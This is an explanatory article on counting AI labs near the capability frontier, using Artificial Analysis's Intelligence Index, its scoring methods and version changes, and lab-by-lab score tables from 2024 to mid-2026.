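# How Many AI Labs Have Models Near the Capability Frontier

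## What is being counted, and how the Intelligence Index works

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Dozens of companies and institutes train their own general-purpose language models, and each organisation counts as one AI lab however many models it has. The frontier is the highest score that any publicly testable model has reached by a given date. The near-frontier count is the number of labs whose best model comes close to that score. People mostly cite the count in arguments about convergence, the claim that the gaps between the leading lab and the others are shrinking. A rule that binds only the leading lab achieves much less if a dozen labs can build something close to the best model.

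People who count the labs near the capability frontier often use the Intelligence Index, a single score out of 100 that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gives to each model it tests.

### The company and its reports

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023 and launched its website in January 2024. Hill-Smith, now chief executive, was building a legal research assistant and kept having to work out which model was good enough for each step. In a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), he said the founders ran every test themselves instead of copying the labs' figures because each lab prompted its models differently. Such differences can determine the ranking when labs are only a few points apart. He said that Google, for example, gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples for every topic on a general-knowledge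 test because it wanted the model to beat GPT-4.

Artificial Analysis's website is free. The company earns money from businesses that subscribe to its reports and data, and from AI companies that pay for private benchmarking of their own products. Its 2025 year-end report advertises subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter, along with "AI Launch Support", which offers labs performance figures and independent validation for a new model. So the company sells services to the same kind of firm that it ranks, though Hill-Smith told Latent Space that nobody pays to appear on the site. The company also opens accounts under other names and reruns its tests through them, in case a lab has supplied a better model for testing than its customers get. This is a sensible guard against that kind of manipulation, but it does less about a subtler problem, which is that the company chooses the tests and has clients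 among the labs it tests.

Some of the friendly coverage of Artificial Analysis comes from its investors. The company lists the AI researcher Andrew Ng among its backers, and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article on the site of Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, discloses the investment. Shawn Wang, known as swyx, who conducted the Latent Space interview, is also on the list.

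Artificial Analysis publishes its State of AI reports in a public Highlights edition and a full edition for subscribers, which has more detail on new releases, prices and trends. Public editions cover the first three quarters of 2025 and the year as a whole. The company also offers free highlights of a 2024 review and of a May 2025 report on China.

The chart behind the count appears in these reports and, in a live version, on the company's trends page, where Artificial Analysis describes it as the highest Intelligence Index "achieved by each AI lab". Each lab gets one bar, which shows the score of its best model. When version 5 of the index came out in October 2026, two labs held the first five places, so those five models would have been reduced to two bars. The lab charts in the Q2 and Q3 2025 editions are labeled "non-exhaustive", so counting their bars gives only a minimum number of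 labs.

### From test answers to one score

The index is a weighted average of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked in a fixed way. Artificial Analysis publishes its procedure and gives every model the same instructions, with no worked examples. Reasoning models are those trained to produce a long chain of working before they answer. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, is 0.6 for these models and 0 for ordinary ones, unless the lab recommends another value. Ordinary models may write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments), while reasoning models may write as many as their developers allow. If a request fails for technical reasons, the software retries it up to 30 times, and staff review any that still fail.

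Most of the tests use a measure called pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and k is the number of attempts across all tasks and repeats. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, has 66 tasks, and each model tries each task three times, so k is 198. A model that succeeds in 99 of those attempts scores 50%. The repeats make the average less noisy but don't give a model extra chances to pass a task, because every attempt counts toward the score.

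Hill-Smith told Latent Space in January 2026 that the company chooses the number of repeats so that the whole index is accurate to within about one point at 95% confidence. The index has gone through several versions since then. The margin covers only random variation between runs, not whether the tests are the right ones.

Programs do some of the marking. A Terminal-Bench task, for example, passes only if every automatic check passes. Language models mark other tests. An OpenAI model grades HLE-Diamond, AA-Omniscience and GDP.pdf, and a second OpenAI model does part of the grading for FrontierCode. These four tests make up 45% of the index by the weights in the table below, and they all depend at least partly on a judge from one of the ranked labs. This probably matters very little when the judge checks a short answer against a key. It could matter more in AA-Briefcase, where the judge decides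 which of two business reports has the better analysis. To reduce favouritism towards any one model family, the company draws judges for that test from panels of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model has to do | Tasks × attempts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
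| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce the files for multi-week business projects | 91 × 1 | 15% |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across simulated office software | 657 × 1 | 5% |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 100 × 5 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source code well enough for a maintainer to accept it | 132 × 3 | 15% |
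| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete computing tasks through a command line | 66 × 3 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research workflows through a command line | 70 × 3 | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 × 5 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or admit to not knowing | 3,000 × 1 | 15% |
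| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from many fields | 1,000 × 1 | 10% |

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, accuracy (weighted at 10%) and the non-hallucination rate (5%). The non-hallucination rate is how often a model declines to answer, rather than giving a wrong answer, among the questions it doesn't get right. So a model that declined every question would get all 5 points for non-hallucination and none of the 10 for accuracy.

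AA-Briefcase needs a conversion, because its result is an Elo rating and not a percentage. Elo ratings come from chess and express how often one competitor beats another. Here the judges compare two models' work on the same task, and the company turns the pass-or-fail marks into artificial matches and combines everything into one number, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort sits at 1000. To fit that number into the index, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, treating anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. The best rating that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at the launch of version 5 was 1812, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5:

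(1812 − 500) / 2000 = 0.656

0.656 × 15 = 9.8 index points

The reference model's Elo of 1000 converts to 0.25, which adds 3.75 points to the index. Every 100 Elo points add 0.75 index points. The other eight evaluations contribute in the same way, but without the Elo conversion.

Index totals rebuilt from their parts may not match the official ones, because the company freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins the index, while the rating on the website can keep changing. For this reason, Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of language-model designs with their index scores, copies the official totals and warns against reconstructing them.

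Many current models have an effort setting, which also affects their score. At the version 5 launch, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum. Each lab's bar shows its highest score, so the count compares labs at their most expensive settings, which may be far from what most customers use.

### Why the tests keep changing

Artificial Analysis usually drops a test because of saturation, meaning that leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. It removed three popular tests for this reason in version 4.0, released in January 2026. Two of these were the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro and the competition mathematics test AIME 2025. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 96.88% on AIME 2025. In June, Artificial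 Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. It dropped the science test GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason.

The other reason is that labs can prepare for a test they can see. Questions may leak into the training data. Even without leaks, as Hill-Smith pointed out to Latent Space, researchers who know what will be measured find ways to improve at exactly that, and scores rise faster than general ability. Artificial Analysis has responded by relying more on tests whose questions or answers stay private. The private share was 40% of the index in version 4.2, double that of version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and version 5 raised it to 60%.

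| Version | In use | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.3 | January 2024 – February 2025 | Question-and-answer tests and short programming exercises |
| 2.0–2.2 | February – September 2025 | Seven tests at launch, covering knowledge, science, mathematics and coding |
| 3.0 | September – December 2025 | First tests of models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools |
| 4.0 | January – June 2026 | Adds office work, factual reliability and research physics; drops three saturated tests |
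| 4.1–4.1.1 | June – September 2026 | More weight on agent tasks; drops IFBench |
| 4.2–4.3.2 | September – October 2026 | Adds AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and AutomationBench-AA; drops GPQA Diamond |
| 5.0 | October – November 2026 | Adds FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; swaps in harder or cleaner versions of three tests |
| 5.0.1 | Since November 2026 | Regrades all models on CritPt v2 |

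These changes are reasonable, but they directly affect the count. Labs' scores bunch together near the ceiling of a saturated test and spread out again when the test is replaced, even if no model has changed. CritPt v2, for example, has 70 problems, but the company scores models on only 40 of them, having removed the 30 that seven frontier models all solved in all five attempts. If two of those seven models differ by seven problems, the gap between them is 10 percentage points on the full set and 17.5 on the hard subset. The second number is more useful for telling the leaders apart, but someone who compared it with last year's gap would think the models had diverged when only the test had changed. Overall scores shift too. The top score fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 of the index came in, as VentureBeat reported, even though no model had got worse.

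Scores for the early years are also weaker because the index began in January 2024, so the models of 2023, including GPT-4, were scored afterwards on tests that the company chose later. With each new version, the company also has to decide which old models to test again, and for version 5 it seems to have chosen very few. On November 2, 2026, Raschka found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page on the company's site. Globaia, which had used the index for a public chart covering the race between labs from 2023 onward, switched to a different measure that month because version 5 covered only the newest models. A count from 2023 to the present therefore requires joining several versions or using a measure meant for long comparisons, such as the Progress Index that Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5.

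### How near is near

There are at least three ways to define "near the frontier." A points cutoff includes every lab whose best score is within, say, 5 points of the top score. A percentage cutoff includes every lab whose best score is at least, say, 90% of the top score. A time cutoff includes a lab if the frontier first reached that lab's current best score no more than a set number of months ago.

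The choice of cutoff can change the count even among the best-known labs. In its Q3 2025 Highlights edition, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported version 3.0 scores of 68 for OpenAI's best model, 65 for xAI's, 63 for Anthropic's and 60 for Google's. A 5-point cutoff includes three of these labs, while a 10-point cutoff includes all four. Anthropic's model is exactly 5 points behind OpenAI's, so the index's margin of error could put it on either side of the 5-point cutoff.

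A cutoff set as a share of the top score also allows a different gap in points when the scale resets. A 90 percent cutoff allows a gap of 7.3 points when the top score is 73, but only 5 points when it is 50. A cutoff in months is less sensitive to a sudden jump by the leader. If the leader releases a model 10 points better than anything before it, every other lab falls 10 points further behind, but a lab that was six months behind the day before is still six months behind. A cutoff in months seems closest to what people usually mean by catching up, but it needs scores that are comparable over time, which are hard to get because the index changes between versions.

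None of the public editions for 2025 states a cutoff. In the first-quarter edition, Artificial Analysis (2025) named ten labs at or near the frontier, and in the second, Artificial Analysis (2025) wrote of "a number of AI Labs". In the third, the founders wrote in their letter that "over a dozen others" were "mere months behind" the four leaders, without saying how many months. Even the list of leaders is inconsistent in the year-end edition, where Artificial Analysis named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one page and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic on the next, perhaps because the second headline opens with the same words as one from the previous quarter. A count with a definite meaning has to be calculated from the scores, with its cutoff, index version and date stated.

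### What the count leaves out

Models that a lab keeps to itself do not count, so a lab may have a much stronger model in-house than its bar on the chart shows.

Some models are neither fully public nor secret. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60, although nobody could use it at the time, and the best available model, Claude Opus 4.8, at 56. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46, which put it 10 points behind the best available model and 14 behind Fable 5. The live charts mark some models as having no public API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. Scores can also be provisional. Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis's page for a model sometimes shows an estimate while an independent evaluation is pending. Even a lab with a very good model is missing from the count if that model has neither public access nor an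 estimate.

The index is also mostly a test of English text. Some of its tasks include images, but Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately, so strength in those areas adds little to a lab's score. A lab's bar also doesn't show how much of the work the lab did itself. NVIDIA came near the frontier in early 2025 with Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra, which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open weights model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The two companies still counted as separate labs.

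## 2023 to mid-2025: from one leading lab to about ten

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year passed before another lab had a better model, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research institute Epoch AI produces this index by combining many benchmarks. No model since has led it for even a third as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

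### Catching up with GPT-4

Artificial Analysis scored the models of 2023 and 2024 with version 1 of its index, then called the Quality Index, which averaged four tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Its *AI Review 2024 Highlights* (2024) gives the original GPT-4 a score of 74. By mid-December 2024, six other labs had reached that score: Google (82), Anthropic (80), the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba (77), Amazon (75), Meta (74) and the French start-up Mistral (74). Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek were just short, at 72.

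So nine labs, counting OpenAI, had models roughly as good as GPT-4. But GPT-4 was 21 months old by then, and OpenAI's new model, o1, scored 90. By calculation from the same scores, only OpenAI was within 5 points of the frontier, and only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within 10. Two months earlier, *OpenAI’s lead over other AI companies has largely vanished* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, had covered a State of AI report from a different organisation. Its headline was roughly true of models like GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released a preview of o1.

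Reasoning models account for the whole gap. Without them, the highest score in the December chart is 82, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Four labs are within 5 points of the top, and all nine are within 10.

### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

A reasoning model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again before giving an answer. This helps most with problems that take many steps. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, o1 scored 74.4% and OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o scored 9.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). But o1 was nearly six times as expensive and 30 times slower. Epoch AI found that the frontier it measures advanced by 14 points a year once the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

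Other labs copied the method quickly. Alibaba released a preview of its reasoning model QwQ in November 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. An early-2025 China edition of Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) gave R1 a score of 89, one point below o1, and concluded that Chinese labs had "largely replicated" o1's intelligence within months.

The later scores suggest why so many labs reached the frontier at about the same time. In the May 2025 China edition of Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025), which used version 2 of the index, the December 2024 release of DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, scored 46. R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from V3 and released a month later, scored 60. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which can run with or without reasoning, scored 62 with it and 47 without. A lab with a good ordinary model could therefore gain about 15 points from an extra stage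 of training, without first building a larger model.

R1 also mattered because DeepSeek published its weights. In *Trends Across the AI Frontier*, a talk from about June 2025, Cameron described how the gap between open weights and proprietary models had closed during 2024, reopened with o1 and closed again with R1. In the first-quarter 2025 edition, Artificial Analysis noted that newer proprietary models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had widened the gap again. DeepSeek narrowed it in May, and Artificial Analysis reported in the next edition that xAI's Grok 4 had widened it once more. Epoch AI puts the average lag of the best open weights models at three months on its own scale. Open weights models seem to keep catching up to where the leader was a few months earlier, rather than converging steadily.

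DeepSeek's May update raised R1's score from 60 to 68, matching the gain from o1 to its successor, o3. In *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025), Artificial Analysis described DeepSeek as tied for second place in the world. DeepSeek kept the architecture and changed only the later stages of training.

The January release caused turmoil in the stock market, while the update passed quietly, almost the reverse of what one would expect from their scores. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, Zvi attributed the first reaction to a mix of narratives, including the claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for six million dollars, and called R1 impressive but not terribly surprising. The January model did change the count, because on the early-2025 scores DeepSeek was the only lab with an independently measured model within 5 points of OpenAI's.

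### The list of ten and the chart of seventeen

Artificial Analysis described "a more and more crowded frontier" in the first-quarter edition. It named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the big five US labs, and said that NVIDIA, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Amazon had joined them near the frontier. Despite its title, the edition covers models released as late as April 2025.

That list can be checked against a chart in the May China edition, which gives scores on version 2 of the index for the best model from each of 17 labs. The public copy is labeled "preliminary draft", and an asterisk marks scores that Artificial Analysis estimated rather than measured.

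| Lab | Country | Best model in the chart | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | o4-mini (high) | 70 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | China | R1 (May 2025) | 68 | 2 |
| Google | US | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 2 |
| xAI | US | Grok 3 Mini Reasoning (high) | 67 | 3 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4 Thinking | 65 | 5 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 62 | 8 |
| ByteDance | China | Seed-Thinking-v1.5 | 62* | 8 |
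| Baidu | China | ERNIE X1 | 60* | 10 |
| Tencent | China | Hunyuan T1 | 59* | 11 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K1.5 | 58* | 12 |
| Zhipu | China | GLM-Z1-32B | 56 | 14 |
| StepFun | China | Step-R1-V-Mini | 55* | 15 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-7B | 54 | 16 |
| Baichuan | China | M1 (preview) | 52* | 18 |
| Meta | US | Llama 4 Maverick | 51 | 19 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-Text-01 | 40 | 30 |
| 01.AI | China | Yi-Lightning | 37* | 33 |

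A 5-point cutoff gives five labs, four American and one Chinese. A 10-point cutoff gives eight, four from each country. A cutoff of 63, which is 90% of the top score, gives the same five labs as the 5-point cutoff.

Two of the labs are exactly on a boundary, Anthropic at 5 points and Baidu at 10. The chart also leaves out some labs. On another page of the same edition, NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron Ultra appears to have a score of 61, which would bring the number of labs within 10 points to nine.

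In this chart, six of the ten labs on the first-quarter list are within 10 points of the top score, or seven if NVIDIA's 61 is right. Meta is 19 points behind. Mistral and Amazon aren't in the chart, but Mistral Large 2 scored no more than about 40 elsewhere in the edition. ByteDance and Baidu are within 10 points but aren't on the list, perhaps because Artificial Analysis had not tested their models itself.

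No points cutoff would reproduce the list. One wide enough to include Meta would include 15 of the chart's 17 labs, even Xiaomi, whose model had only 7 billion parameters. A more charitable reading is that the company was partly thinking of models without reasoning. In that group, Llama 4 Maverick was close behind the leader, DeepSeek's V3. But by then the two kinds of model were at least 15 points apart, so a lab could be near the top of that group and still be far from the frontier.

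The same edition is also inconsistent about Mistral. The list of ten includes the French lab, but on the page about countries, Artificial Analysis wrote that models from outside the US and China "don't currently compete for frontier intelligence". "About ten" is a reasonable estimate rather than a measurement of how many labs were in serious contention in the first half of 2025.

### How fast the count grew

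The December 2024 review and the two China editions provide enough data to calculate three counts over about six months. Figures in brackets leave out labs that qualify only on estimated scores.

| Date | Index version | Top score | Within 5 points | Within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 | 90 | 1 | 3 |
| Early 2025 | 1 | 90 | 3 (2) | 9 (5) |
| May 2025 | 2 | 70 | 5 (5) | 8 (6) |

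The measured counts rise throughout, from one lab to five at the narrower cutoff and from three to six at the wider one. The switch to version 2 of the index probably makes this growth look smaller than it was, because its harder tests spread the scores out. For example, o1 led MiniMax-Text-01 by 14 points on version 1 and by 22 on version 2. So a lab within 5 points in May met a stricter standard than a lab within 5 points in December.

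The count in the early-2025 row depends heavily on whether the frontier is set by o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. Artificial Analysis estimated o3's score at 94. If that score is the frontier, the number of labs within 10 points falls from nine to four, and two of those four qualify only on estimated scores.

### The case for convergence

Artificial Analysis reported during 2025 that OpenAI had lost its dominance. It wrote in its May China edition that there were now "multiple contenders for AI leadership" in the US, as Google, xAI and Anthropic narrowed the gap. By the second-quarter edition, xAI's Grok 4 had taken first place with a score of 73, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro with 71, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 70 and DeepSeek R1 with 68, so four labs were within 5 points. Artificial Analysis pointed out that xAI had reached first place less than 500 days after launching its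 first models. This suggests that an early start and years of accumulated know-how don't protect a leader very well.

The company called this the first time OpenAI had lost the frontier, but that is true only on some measures. On Epoch's scale, Claude 3 Opus had already taken the lead in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro led briefly in spring 2025, before o3 came out.

In the May edition, Artificial Analysis found that the US lead over China had fallen from more than a year to less than three months. Release dates are roughly consistent with this. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out at the end of March 2025, and DeepSeek matched its score about two months later. Both scores were measured rather than estimated.

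The number of labs near the frontier depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. Version 2 of the Intelligence Index consisted of questions and programming problems with checkable answers, the kind of task that reasoning training improves most. It did not test long tasks that require tools. A lab that had copied the reasoning method well might therefore have looked closer to the frontier on this index than on a broader one.

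Artificial Analysis also pointed out that labs were releasing new frontier models about every three months, and that open weights models gave other labs something to build on, as Meta's Llama had for NVIDIA. This explains both how labs catch up and why they fall behind again. Grok 4 raised the top score by only 3 points, but that alone would put Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu more than 10 points behind if they had released nothing better since May. The chart's count of labs within 10 points of the top would then fall from eight to five.

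### Estimates and two countries

The estimated scores weaken the wider count. Artificial Analysis based them on "company claims and comparable results where available", although it normally avoids using labs' own figures. All seven estimates in the May chart are for Chinese labs. Without them, the number of Chinese labs within 10 points falls from four to two, compared with four American labs.

If the estimates were all 2 points too high, Baidu would drop out and the total would fall to seven labs. If they were all 2 points too low, Tencent and Moonshot would raise it to ten. An error of that size is quite plausible, since the early-2025 China edition gives Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 Turbo an estimated score of 76 in a table and apparently 73 in a chart on the previous page. The 5-point count is much more reliable because Artificial Analysis had measured all five labs' models itself.

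The other difficulty for the argument is that Artificial Analysis's second-quarter edition described the global frontier as "highly concentrated" in the US and China. It used "frontier" loosely, since the same page credited the company Upstage with bringing South Korea "to the frontier for the first time". Still, every lab in the second-quarter headline scores was American or Chinese. The May chart isn't evidence either way, because it was designed to compare American and Chinese labs and included no others.

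Labs can converge in capability while remaining concentrated in a few countries. Having eight labs near the frontier makes it hard for any one company to control the technology, but it is less of an obstacle to regulation if each lab answers to one of two governments. The open weights models from these labs are still much harder to control once anyone can download them.

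## Mid-2025 to September 2026: more contenders and changing leaders

OpenAI retook first place from xAI in the third quarter of 2025, when it released GPT-5. In Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025), GPT-5 led with 68 points, followed by xAI's Grok 4, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models from these four American labs filled the top seven places. Most of the dozen or more labs that the founders placed a few months behind were Chinese. The commentary on the lab chart named Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (called Zhipu in earlier charts) as keeping up. Meta had dropped out of contention; it had reorganised its AI work and released no new model since April.

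The scores are hard to reconcile with a headline in the same edition that called the race "closer than ever". Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q2 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) put the first lab 5 points ahead of the fourth, DeepSeek. A quarter later, the gap was 8 points and DeepSeek had left the top four. However, some of that change came from the index itself, which had moved from version 2 to version 3 in between.

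### What rescoring did to the gaps

Grok 4 scored 73 on the earlier version and 65 on the later one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70 and 60. The change in tests alone widened the gap between them from 3 points to 5.

Version 4.0, released in January 2026, had a larger effect. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of the version 4.0 leaderboard from June 7, includes new scores for several older models. The gaps below are calculated from those scores and the earlier ones.

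| Models compared | Gap on version 2 | Gap on version 3 | Gap on version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 5 | – |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 8 | 10 |
| o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | – | 6 |
| o1 and Llama 4 Maverick | 11 | – | 5 |

The harder tests widened the score gaps among stronger models and narrowed them among weaker ones. On version 4.0, o1 scores 24 and Llama 4 Maverick 18, since two models that fail most of the tasks can't differ by much. As with the switch to version 2, this made a cutoff in points stricter for labs near the top. A percentage cutoff has the same problem, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had 88% of GPT-5's score on version 3 but 78% on version 4.0.

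### A narrow lead and a wide gap

Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 for its 2025 year-end edition. That edition described OpenAI's lead as "narrower than ever" and, four pages later, reported a "significant gap" between the three leading labs and the next group.

Both descriptions fit the version 4.0 launch scores reported in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 51 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 48. The best open weights model, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, had 42. OpenAI led by only 2 points, while Z.ai was 6 points behind Google. These scores put three labs within 5 points of the top and at least four within 10.

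The edition gives two different top threes, one with Google and one with xAI in its place. The list with Google looks right, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview was third in these scores at the launch. Artificial Analysis named Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and MiniMax as China's frontier labs. It left out Alibaba, which had the best Chinese score less than six months later.

The edition has a page on South Korea, where the government was running a competition to build national models. It chose five companies in August 2025 and had cut the list to three by January 2026, with a fourth place still to fill. The winners get public money and guaranteed access to large numbers of AI chips. Korea had several new labs that could train large models from scratch, which is an achievement, but they were a long way from the top. Artificial Analysis was generous in crediting the programme with "producing multiple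 near-frontier AI labs". On a copy of the version 4.0 leaderboard from May 2026, the best model from LG AI Research, which Artificial Analysis had called the clear Korean front-runner, scored 32. This was 19 points below GPT-5.2, the leader when the edition came out, and 29 below the leader in May.

### Eleven labs in June 2026

There seems to be no public State of AI edition for 2026, so a count for that year has to use dated index results. Early June is the best date for the count, just before a new model and a new index version changed the results. The table combines the MEO Advisors copy with lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese copy from May 31 that includes Moonshot's and Meta's best models. All scores are on version 4.0 of the index.

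| Lab | Country | Best model | Score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 0 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 1.2 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 4.2 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7 Max | 56.6 | 4.8 |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 6.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | about 7 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 7.6 |
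| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 | 53.2 | 8.2 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 52 | about 9 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 9.9 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM 5.1 | 51.4 | 10.0 |

Four labs are within 5 points of Claude Opus 4.8, and a cutoff at 90% of the top score also gives four. Eleven labs are within 10 points, counting Z.ai, which is exactly 10 points behind. In May 2025, five labs were within 5 points of the top score and eight were within 10.

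The wider count depends less on the exact cutoff than Z.ai's position suggests. The next lab down on either copy is Amazon, at 45, so any cutoff from 10 points to almost 16 gives the same eleven labs. The narrower count is less certain, because Google and Alibaba are both inside its cutoff by less than a point, which is within the index's margin of error.

Copies can contain mistakes, and the Chinese one has at least one obvious mix-up, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 41 and its successor Gemini 3.0 Flash at 10. But Artificial Analysis published matching scores for eight of the eleven labs, so only the scores for xAI, Meta and Z.ai depend on the copies. Artificial Analysis (2026) published the top two scores when Opus 4.8 took the lead on May 28. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) has the scores for Google, Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek, and its *MiniMax-M3* (2026)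 has MiniMax's. Alibaba's is on a slide from a June talk by George Cameron, which Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* reproduces.

All eleven labs are American or Chinese. France's Mistral, one of the ten labs near the frontier on the early-2025 list, dropped out with a score of 39. Meta had returned to within 10 points in one generation of models. Llama 4 Maverick scores 18 on this version, far too low to be counted, and Muse Spark scores 52.

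Open weights models had also gained ground. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis put the best of them 6 points behind GPT-5.5, compared with about 13 points behind the leader a year earlier. Both gaps use version 4.0 of its index, so this is better evidence than most comparisons over time. But the starting date makes the gain look larger, because DeepSeek's much stronger R1 update came out only a month later. In the June talk, Cameron estimated that open weights models had trailed proprietary ones by roughly three to nine months since 2023.

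### How one launch and one revision shrank the count

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 64.9, nearly 5 points above any other lab's best model. By a calculation from these scores, the number of labs within 5 points of the top fell that day from four to two, and the number within 10 points fell from eleven to four. MiniMax missed the 10-point cutoff by 0.2 points.

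The count of eleven was accurate, but it included seven labs that were close to the cutoff, between 6 and 10 points behind the leader. A 3.5-point rise in the top score was enough to remove all seven, even though none of the other labs had become less capable.

A week later, Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Version 4.1 gave half the weight to three tests of models working as agents, which cover office work, command-line tasks, and customer service for a bank. Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, so the fairest comparison is with Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was still about a point behind Opus 4.8, but the gap grew from 4 points to 10 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from about 7 to 12 for MiniMax M3, and from about 7 to 13 for Kimi K2.6.

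Earlier results suggest why the open weights models lost so much ground. Artificial Analysis had found that the three best open weights models scored 43% to 46% on Terminal-Bench Hard, the older command-line test, while GPT-5.5 scored 61%. On research-level physics, the three models scored 4% to 12% and GPT-5.5 scored 27%. Version 4.0 had combined these scores with scores from tests on which most good models did well. For example, MiniMax M3 scored 93% on the science test GPQA Diamond.

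The new tests are closer to the work that companies now want from these models, so the eleven labs of early June probably looked closer to the leader than they were. But Artificial Analysis chose the harder tests partly because they "better separate frontier models", so some of the separation in the new results comes from that choice.

### From two labs to six, or from eleven

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (July 17, 2026) lists six labs with a model above 50 on the index, up from two in early June. The six were Anthropic (60), OpenAI (59), Moonshot (57), xAI (54), Z.ai (51) and Meta (51). xAI, OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot had all released models since July 8.

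The count of two labs with a model over 50 in early June is based on version 4.1, which did not exist until the middle of that month. On version 4.0, which was in use in early June, all eleven labs in the table above had a model over 50.

The growth within version 4.1 cannot be explained by a change of tests, and Moonshot is the clearest example. Kimi K2.6 scored 43, 17 points below Fable 5. Its successor, Kimi K3, was released less than three months later and scored 57, only 3 points below Fable 5. Artificial Analysis noted that one or two labs at a time had held the frontier for most of the period since late 2022, whereas the top three models now came from three labs and were within 3 points of each other.

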